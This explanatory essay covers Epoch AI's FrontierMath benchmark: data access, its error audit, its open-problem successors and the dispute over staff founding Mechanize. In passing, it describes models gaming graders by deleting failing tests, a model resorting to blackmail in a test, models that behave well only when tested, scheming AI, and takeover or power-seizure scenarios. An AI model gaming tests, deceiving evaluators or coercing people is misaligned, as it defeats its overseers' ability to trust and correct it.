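Even a complete holdout set has a weakness. Models normally run on their developers' servers, so Epoch has to send OpenAI the text of a held-out problem to test an OpenAI model on it. The solution stays secret, but Epoch relies on OpenAI not to keep or study the problem. Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers "for data security". That service produced so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems from the lower tiers, which made the score less precise.

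### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch found a more basic problem in 2026. On 11 May it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After people had checked the results, it released a corrected version on 12 June:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
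| **Total** | **350** | **135** | **12** | **338** |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. The share was only slightly lower in Tier 4 than in the rest, at 38%, despite the symposium and the expert panel. This suggests that a few specialists cannot reliably catch mistakes in problems that take other specialists hours or days to solve.

Older scores were therefore too low. If a third of the problems had wrong answers or unusable wording, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%. The 40.7% result that settled the forecasting question for the end of 2025 came from this faulty version, and could have been as high as 61% on the sound problems alone. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a Backlist page that collects posts about AI, reports that correcting the benchmark raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same.

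The errors could also help show whether OpenAI trained its models on Epoch's solutions. A model trained on them would tend to repeat a wrong stored answer, while a model that solved the problem correctly would often give a different one. Epoch could count how often each company's models gave the original wrong answers. If OpenAI's models gave them much more often than other companies' models, especially on problems outside the holdout sets, this would be strong evidence that they had been trained on the solutions.

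Epoch AI says that OpenAI paid it for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, which presumably supported this correction. OpenAI owns the faulty problems, so it is reasonable for it to pay for repairs. But a company with models on the leaderboard paid for changes that raised those models' scores, although the small effect on rankings suggests that OpenAI gained no special advantage. Epoch disclosed the payment in its list of clients. The page for the corrected benchmark mentions only OpenAI's funding of the original and links to a statement on conflicts of interest, so a reader could easily miss the 2026 payment.

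GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems in September 2026, a score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. According to an OpenAI table reproduced by the software company Vellum, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each scored 87.8% (36 problems), and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% (30 problems).

Access to the solutions alone could not have produced Astra's score. Epoch had removed only seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems must have remained. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. This reasoning fails only if Epoch moved some problems out of the holdout set or if OpenAI saw the held-out solutions during the audit it paid for. A statement from Epoch on both points would remove this doubt.

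Anthropic's results also limit how much OpenAI's access could have helped. Fable 5.1 solved only four fewer problems than Astra, without access to the private set. Some or all of that difference may be because Astra is the better model.

### Benchmarks of unsolved problems

Epoch needed a test that would stay useful once models could solve Tier 4. It chose problems that nobody has solved, which also means there are no solutions to leak. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began with 14 problems, as described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. The full version followed in July 2026.

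Some unsolved problems can be marked because their answers are much easier to check than to find. One of the problems is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots, the values that make it zero, have a particular kind of symmetry. The polynomial's Galois group is the set of rearrangements of its roots that preserve all the algebraic relationships between them. For a typical polynomial of degree 23, this group contains all 23! rearrangements, or about 2.6 × 10²². The required polynomial's group, called M23, contains exactly 10,200,960.

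Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists but have never found one. A computer can quickly check any polynomial that a model produces, but even a huge search is unlikely to find a correct one without a new idea. Each problem has its own checking program, which Epoch calls a verifier. For some problems, the verifier gives only strong evidence that an answer is correct. For example, if a model produces a method meant to work for every whole number, the verifier tests it on large numbers for which nobody knows the answer.

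Three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, review the proposed problems. The benchmark sorts problems by how much mathematicians would care about the solution, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". To reach even the lowest level, a problem must be at least ten years old and have had attention from at least two independent teams. The M23 problem is one level below "breakthrough". For the pilot, contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need from a few weeks to ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving a problem. They stressed that these guesses might be little better than noise.

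The benchmark has no percentage score. When someone solves a problem, Epoch publishes the result and retires the problem, since later models could look up the answer. Some problems probably have no solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share is very likely at least 10% and probably below 40%. Because each problem needs a verifier, the benchmark favours problems that ask for a concrete object or procedure, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, over those that require a new theory. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still be poor at much of mathematical research.

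In the pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but made little progress on the open problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as unsolved and stopped working on it. Epoch now gives each model four attempts at every problem, with tools for running code and searching the web.

Epoch and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, have since built a second test from questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 questions that were still open in August 2026 from a list of 652. To earn the point for a conjecture, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The test can therefore include questions that ask for a proof rather than a mathematical object.

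Epoch had avoided Lean in Open Problems, partly because some mathematics is hard to express in it and partly because models might exploit undiscovered bugs. The Erdős set uses Lean despite these drawbacks because it allows a stricter check. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 therefore shows that it can solve very hard problems that have known, checkable answers. The score is much weaker evidence of how often the model can solve problems that mathematicians have not. A low budget may have limited its performance on those problems, but the gap is still large. Models are already useful to researchers in other ways. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, though only 6% credited it with a substantial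 contribution to the research.

### Whether Epoch kept its new rules

Epoch has largely kept its promise to tell the public who pays for its benchmarks. It names OpenAI as a funder beside the FrontierMath scores and explains that the company has exclusive access to part of the data. It also disclosed that xAI paid for the FrontierMath evaluation of Grok 4, and said that Epoch had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results whatever they were. The audit payment is also public, though it is not disclosed in the most obvious place.

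Epoch's promise to tell contributors who is paying is harder to check, because outsiders cannot see what it tells them privately. The best evidence would come from the mathematicians. Epoch also said it would contact the original mathematicians individually. Anyone asked to write a problem now can at least look up Epoch's clients first.

In June 2025, Epoch promised to own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. Tier 4, released the next month, met neither standard. This did not strictly break the promise, because OpenAI had commissioned Tier 4 months earlier and Epoch had excluded it from the new rule. But Epoch's most important new benchmark that year still had the arrangement that its director had just said was undermining confidence.

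Open Problems does follow the rule on ownership, since Epoch developed it independently and is its sole owner. Epoch sells anyone access to the verifiers, and has committed to offering it uniformly and never exclusively. Buyers must tell Epoch and the problem's contributor if they find a solution, which makes it harder for a company to hold back results for a product launch.

As of July 2026, however, OpenAI was the only company that had bought access to the verifiers. It can check as many attempted solutions as it likes, while other developers have to email theirs to Epoch and wait. This again gives OpenAI an advantage, but a smaller one than before, since the verifiers contain no solutions and competitors can buy the same access. Epoch asks interested companies to contact it for details. If it published the price and terms, outsiders could check that every company gets the same offer.

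The Erdős set comes closest to solving the problem of access. The conjectures are public and anyone can run Lean, so a company can check whether its model has succeeded without Epoch's permission or a private copy of the answers.

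## The staff who left to found Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu announced he was leaving Epoch AI to run Mechanize, a start-up that aimed to automate all work. He had apologised for the secrecy around FrontierMath three months earlier. He founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both researchers at Epoch. Epoch says Besiroglu and three other employees left, so one more person presumably joined without the title of founder.

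Barnett had already left Epoch by then. Erdil wrote on X that he and Besiroglu would stay "for another month or so", as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Epoch's associate director was therefore also setting up, for some weeks, a company whose likely customers included the AI developers whose models Epoch tests. Epoch shared the announcement on X and wished the founders luck, which some critics read as an endorsement.

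### The plan to automate all work

Mechanize said it would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data covering everything people do in their jobs. Its founders thought AI models could not yet do most of this work because they were unreliable, handled long tasks poorly and could not follow a plan for long without going wrong. They estimated the potential market by adding up wages, which total about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

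These totals measure how much work there is to automate, but sellers of AI would earn far less. Employers will replace workers only if AI is cheaper, and competition between AI companies would push the price down further. If AI did all of today's paid work at a tenth of the cost, its sellers would take in $6 trillion. Mechanize would get only a small part of that because it supplies material for training AI models and does not sell the models.

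Besiroglu told TechCrunch that automation could raise wages because people would become more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform. That is plausible while automation is incomplete, but no such roles would remain if the company achieved its aim of AI that can do every job. He added that people also receive income from rents, dividends and welfare payments. Rents and dividends go mainly to people who already own property or shares, so everyone else would depend on governments to tax the gains and share them out.

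The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* notes that the founders support ideas such as a universal basic income but have no concrete plan for the transition. Barnett still thinks the project is justified because the benefits of a richer society outweigh the harm from lost jobs. He thought full automation of computer work might take 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil thought it might take 20 to 30.

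### How a training environment works

Mechanize makes reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which an AI model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a reward when it succeeds. Besiroglu compared the work to making "a very boring video game". The company first planned to build simulated offices with email, chat, a web browser and a code editor.

The company soon focused on software engineering. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that each of its environments consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. For example, the prompt might ask the model to stop an online shop from charging Canadian customers sales tax twice. The model gets a copy of the shop's code, which it can read, change and run. The grader then places test orders to check that Canadians pay the tax once and that the change has not broken anything else.

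If the model tries the task 16 times and succeeds four times, training makes the steps in the four successful attempts more likely and those in the other 12 less likely. With common training methods, the model learns little from a task it always completes or always fails, because the attempts all get the same grade. A supplier therefore has to keep making harder tasks as models improve.

Writing the grader is difficult because the model learns whatever earns the reward. If the grader only checks that the shop's own tests pass, and the model can edit those tests, it may learn to delete the one that fails. Training on thousands of such tasks could produce a model that cheats more often.

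Software is a convenient place to start because a computer can grade much of the work. The founders think software engineering may also be among the last kinds of office work that AI fully automates, because senior engineers have to coordinate with colleagues, choose a design and maintain it for years. The Decoder reports that the founders want environments with internet access, realistic tools and several agents working together, which existing environments lack.

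A training environment resembles a benchmark. Like a training environment, FrontierMath gives a model a problem, lets it run code and grades the answer automatically. Epoch uses the grade to measure the model, whereas a developer uses the grade from a training environment to improve the model. Someone who has learned to write hard problems with reliable graders can build either one, which is why the founders' time at Epoch became controversial.

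### Investors and the Google deal

Mechanize's early backers included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil around the time of the launch. Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site, also lists Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. Friedman had paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known benchmark.

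In 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* dates the announcement to 24 April and names three more investors, including Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. If the new investors supplied all $9.1 million at that valuation, they bought less than 2% of the company.

That August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times the April valuation. Google would hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and pay for a licence to its technology, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as simulated environments, benchmarks and grading systems. The licence would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could sell the same technology to Google's competitors.

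Google completed the hiring by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. Besiroglu's LinkedIn page showed that he had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had moved with him. That leaves at most about two dozen people at Mechanize, and Guive Assadi is now its chief executive. IT之家 says the company lost its founding team, though Besiroglu is the only founder it names among those who moved. The only price in these reports is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks. Because Google hired the staff instead of buying the company, it avoided the review that competition authorities give a formal merger.

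The Google deal weakens one argument that some people used in 2025 to dismiss the row over Mechanize, which was that start-ups with huge ambitions usually fail. Google, a leading AI developer, evidently thought Mechanize's staff could improve models that were weak at programming, though the deal doesn't prove that Mechanize has sped up AI. Even $1.5 billion is a tiny fraction of the wages that the founders described as their market, but it is about 300 times what Epoch spent in 2025.

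### The founders' case for faster AI

The founders do not think they are making the world more dangerous. They expect automating ordinary work to create more value than a "country of geniuses" doing research in a data centre, as Barnett and Erdil had already argued in Epoch's newsletter. The opposite view is popular at AI companies.

Critics found this less convincing once Mechanize chose to start with software engineering. Chris Leong, who writes about AI safety on the EA Forum, called the choice even less defensible than the original plan. He feared that automated programmers would help build better AI, which would speed up AI research further. Barnett replied that he thought such a runaway improvement in software was unlikely. He saw programming mainly as a large and growing share of office workers' total pay.

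Google wanted the Mechanize staff to help evaluate and develop its own models, so their work feeds directly into the development of leading AI systems, even if Barnett is right that there will be no runaway improvement. In 2025 one Mechanize investor had defended the company by saying that he worried much less about economically useful AI than about geniuses in a data centre. After the Google deal, it is hard to support work on the first without also supporting work on the second.

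Barnett's main ethical argument is that faster AI progress will bring people alive today large medical and economic benefits sooner, with no predictable long-term harm big enough to outweigh them. The argument depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

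If AI would prevent fewer deaths, or if future generations count too, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. Barnett's conclusion depends on delay doing little to reduce the risk, or on giving little weight to people not yet born. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would reduce the risk by a percentage point should disagree with him, even if they accept his other assumptions.

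In a November 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders argued in detail that the risk is low. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that today's training methods will give AI systems strange goals that nobody intended, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

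Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which hold none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a model directly, so they think it resembles how a brain learns. They expect a model's values to follow its training fairly closely, just as a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

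They also think the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot that praised Hitler, count against its argument. Barnett and colleagues say that such behaviour is rare and reflects human vices, which a model could pick up from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model's friendly behaviour is poor evidence of its goals, since it may be playing a part. The founders reply that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They call the theory unfalsifiable because its supporters say it fits whatever current models do.

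Their last main argument is that engineers can make AI safe gradually, as they did with cars and aircraft. The book says humanity will get only one attempt, because a superintelligent AI that turned hostile would win. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are hard to control but unable to take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which no one can simply switch off but which could not conquer the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that period.

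The reply about evolution is the strongest part of the essay, because training does give developers much finer control than natural selection has. The point about human vices is weaker because, as one reader objected, a single superintelligent human could also cause a disaster simply by being selfish. Another reader pointed out that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today is limited evidence. Gradual correction would fail if a model learned to behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

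The essay also responds to only one book, which is very pessimistic. People can reject Yudkowsky's argument and still worry that AI will help a few people seize power, or that full automation itself will leave most people unable to protect their interests. A critic of Mechanize made the second point in 2025. The critic argued that others gain by trading with people whose work is valuable, but if that work becomes worthless, a powerful AI or its owners may gain more by taking any land or savings those people still own. The essay does not address this objection, which applies directly to Mechanize's goal.

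### What the donors had paid for

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, called Besiroglu "a traitor" in reply to his announcement. Others made a similar charge more carefully, arguing that donors had paid Epoch to reduce the risks of AI, that Mechanize's founders had gained skills or results there that help to speed AI up, and that using these for the new company broke an obligation to the donors.

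The donors' motive is fairly clear, because most of Epoch's money came from an Open Philanthropy programme on the risks of advanced AI. But the funder described the grants as support for research on trends and forecasts, which Epoch delivered. Barnett said he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and that, as far as he knew, the grants contained no condition about it. One critic had written in his accusation that the funders wanted to slow AI. He then changed this to say that they wanted to use capability trends to learn how to make it safer.

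Epoch had given people some reason to think it was a safety group. In 2022 it was willing to withhold research that might encourage faster AI development. It asked EA Forum readers for money in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. A small donor could reasonably have assumed the staff shared the forum's usual concerns about AI. Besiroglu, as a founder and associate director, was more responsible for that impression than Barnett or Erdil, who joined later.

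Barnett had also been open about his opinions. He and Erdil recorded a long podcast debate about AI's future. One listener, who did not accept the usual safety arguments himself, thought the two were close to mocking those arguments by the end. Funders who followed Epoch closely could have known Barnett's views before he left. Nobody showed that any of the three had promised to work only on safety or to avoid AI companies after leaving.

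### Whether Mechanize uses Epoch's work

The founders took useful skills with them. Epoch AI says it had piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, which are much closer to Mechanize's business than mathematics is. Besiroglu had also helped manage an organisation that commissioned hard problems, had experts check them and built automatic graders.

There is much less evidence that Mechanize took results. Barnett wrote that the company did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs "in any substantial capacity". He added that none of the charitable money he had received was funding it. Leong found the statement helpful at first but later complained that words like "meaningfully" left a lot of room for interpretation. Barnett replied that he had denied the accusation clearly and that his critics had offered no evidence for it.

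He was right about the evidence. Suspicion began with questions such as whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for its benchmarks, and some people then assumed they knew the answer. Still, Barnett could have ended much of the argument by saying which Epoch materials, if any, Mechanize had used.

In June 2025 Sevilla wrote that when staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, the organisation "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price", giving priority to its mission. A sale to Mechanize is therefore possible, but the company is not on Epoch's list of clients. Epoch may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000, so a large paid deal is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Epoch could not have sold FrontierMath, because OpenAI owned the problems and Epoch needed its permission to share them.

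Mechanize could also use much of Epoch's work without a deal, because the databases and most of the research are free to everyone, including AI companies. An investor or start-up founder can learn from them which kinds of AI work are growing. One critic suggested that Barnett's knowledge of these trends probably influenced his decision to start the company. If so, he gained from research that is open to anyone, though he had the advantage of discussing it daily with the people who produced it.

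### Whether the founders owed the donors anything

Barnett called it absurd to expect employees to follow the wishes of a former employer's donors forever. He saw no legal or moral rule against changing jobs or changing one's mind.

A more careful critic agreed that a lifelong duty would be unreasonable but thought there could be a temporary one. Governments often restrict what officials can do just after leaving office, partly because even the appearance of using public service for private gain does harm. He imagined a young lawyer who builds her skills and reputation at an environmental charity, then goes straight to a well-paid job at a logging company. Many people would think she had betrayed the charity even if she took no documents. He still said he would probably clear Barnett, because he was not convinced the comparison fitted Epoch.

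The comparison fits an advocacy group better than a research group. An environmental charity exists to oppose the logging company's plans, while Epoch says it exists to inform everyone. Epoch's earlier publishing policy weakens this distinction, but by 2025 its staff were working openly for OpenAI and Google. A researcher who left Epoch for an AI developer was therefore joining one of Epoch's clients or a client's competitor.

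Leong argued that, whatever donors had intended, the founding of Mechanize had damaged trust that many people relied on. He called it a "massive burning of the commons". Forecasting groups need staff with different opinions to avoid bias, and they need outsiders to share information freely. A safety researcher may be less willing to discuss unfinished work with an Epoch analyst who could soon start a company based on what he learned. Leong also expected Epoch to have more trouble raising money.

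The prediction about money was wrong, at least for Epoch's main funder, Coefficient Giving, which made its largest grant to Epoch in October 2026, well after the dispute. The effect on trust is much harder to measure, because researchers who stop confiding in Epoch don't usually say so.

Yarrow Bouchard, another forum member, objected that Leong wanted two incompatible things. Some staff who think faster AI is good will eventually act on that belief, but if Epoch hires only people who fear AI, its forecasts will tend to reflect their assumptions. David Mathers pointed to people who doubt that advanced AI will come soon but would still rather not speed it up. Epoch could hire more of them, although a team chosen for its opinion on acceleration would no longer represent the full range of views.

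Money may create a bias that careful hiring cannot remove. A reader of Leong's post noted that people optimistic about AI can find business opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic. An Epoch researcher who concludes that AI is safe and valuable can start a company and perhaps sell it to Google, while one who concludes that AI is too dangerous to build has no comparable prospect. Epoch could reduce the problem by requiring staff to disclose plans to start an AI company and taking them off related work until they leave.

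The charge of betrayal is therefore weak against Barnett and Erdil, who had no known duty to the donors beyond doing the research. Barnett, at least, had also made his views public. The charge is somewhat stronger against Besiroglu, who helped found Epoch when it presented itself as cautious about speeding up AI, and who stayed for some weeks after announcing a company in the same field. Even in his case, there is no evidence that he broke a promise or took anything belonging to Epoch.

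### Sevilla's views and Epoch's neutrality

Jaime Sevilla's comments made the dispute worse. He wrote that he had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical about the risks as he learned more. He supports faster development overall so that people can benefit earlier. When a forum user mistakenly assumed Sevilla was joining Mechanize, he said he would stay at Epoch and had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch's work did more good.

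He was less dismissive of AI's dangers than some critics suggested. In posts on X, he put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15%. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but worried more about a small group gaining too much power and about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence because governments and companies no longer need them. His median date for nearly full automation of society was 2045. He also opposed export controls on AI because he thought AI would go better as a widely shared technology than as a military one.

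Sevilla's reason for wanting AI sooner upset people most. He wrote that he "selfishly" cared about his friends and family benefiting, and that whether rapid growth came in 10 years or in 20 could matter a great deal to his older relatives. He said he would not endanger them, himself or others alive today for a small decrease in the long-term risk, and that it wasn't his place to make such a decision alone.

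Several forum users answered that effective altruism asks people to count everyone's interests equally. Others thought this criticism unfair, since few members of the movement claim to care about strangers as much as their own parents. And Sevilla's relatives could benefit only if AI also went well for many other people. The underlying disagreement is about how much to risk the interests of future generations for the sake of people alive now, and Sevilla would probably have caused less offence if he had put it that way without mentioning his family.

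One of his examples also suggests that he had not worked out an exact position. He said he would refuse to wait 100 years for AI even if waiting cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead. But he would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk 100 times smaller, which would be 0.15%, less than one percentage point below the 1% he rejected. He stressed that he did not think humanity faced such a choice.

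Sevilla distinguished his opinions from Epoch's. He said the staff held many different views, and that this helped them work out what would happen. He also said people could use Epoch's work whatever they believed, and gave AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* as examples. Both rely heavily on Epoch's data, and he disagrees with both. This is good evidence that his views don't stop people with other opinions from using the figures. But his views could still influence which questions Epoch studies, since as director he has more say in that than anyone else.

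Epoch formally answered in a June 2025 statement, in which Sevilla called the organisation "decidedly neutral" on AI progress but admitted that many of its projects may help advance AI. FrontierMath gave OpenAI a hard test for its models, and Epoch's research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, can help developers plan training.

Similarly, a study of what limits AI growth informs regulators and shows companies which problem to solve next. The companies may gain more because they have the money to act quickly. Epoch can honestly claim to be neutral about what should happen even if its work helps one side more than the other. It could answer critics who fear faster AI by explaining how it weighed the public benefit of projects like FrontierMath against the help they give developers.

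### The argument for returning unspent money

One forum commenter asked whether a change of view could oblige Epoch to return donations. In February 2023, Epoch was raising funds for its work up to September 2025, so in 2025 it may still have been spending money from donors who had supported a more safety-minded organisation. If those donors would have refused to give had they known how Epoch's views would change, the commenter thought Epoch might have an ethical duty to return the remaining money or pass it to another group. He compared this to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate and should not use progressives' donations to promote its new position. He said he was not accusing Epoch of anything.

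The comparison with a campaign group overstates the change at Epoch, because donors paid mainly for data and forecasts and received them. Another commenter asked where such a refund rule would end, since the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours had also shifted its focus, towards AI, and few people would expect it to refund old donations. Forcing charities to return money whenever their leaders changed their minds would also discourage leaders from admitting that they had.

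Shorter grants would give donors more chances to reconsider, but they would also increase a large funder's power over the organisation, and Epoch already depends heavily on one large funder.

Open Philanthropy was in the best position to object, because people who had worked there sat on Epoch's board. It gave more unrestricted money instead, as did its successor, Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also donated to Epoch twice in 2026. The big donors therefore have a weak case for a refund, because they knew about the dispute and kept giving. Small donors from 2022 and 2023 had less information, so Epoch could have written to them about its changed outlook and offered to return any unspent money, though the sums would probably have been tiny.

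### Apollo Research and Google DeepMind

Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, had earlier left to create Apollo Research. It studies scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate, and also works on evaluations and ways to keep AI systems under control. Sevilla cited Hobbhahn and Besiroglu as examples of staff who had started organisations based on very different beliefs about AI. He wrote that it is natural for people to leave when their goals no longer match Epoch's mission.

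Hobbhahn's case shows that critics of Mechanize did not object to people using their Epoch experience elsewhere. He also left donor-funded Epoch and started an organisation in a related field, Apollo. One forum user concluded that the complaints about broken norms were really a disagreement about whether speeding up AI is wrong. That is largely true, but there was some reason to treat the two cases differently. Apollo's work serves the purpose of Open Philanthropy's AI programme, whereas the programme's staff might well have seen Mechanize as working against it.

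Besiroglu's move to Google DeepMind gives Epoch a more practical problem. Epoch scores Google's models, has sold research to Google DeepMind, and now has a co-founder there whose former team is working to improve those models. Besiroglu was associate director while Epoch was building FrontierMath, so he may have seen benchmark problems that Google is not supposed to have. Nothing suggests that he has passed any on. If Epoch published which private benchmark material departing staff have seen and what they have agreed to keep confidential, other AI companies could judge whether its tests are still fair to them.
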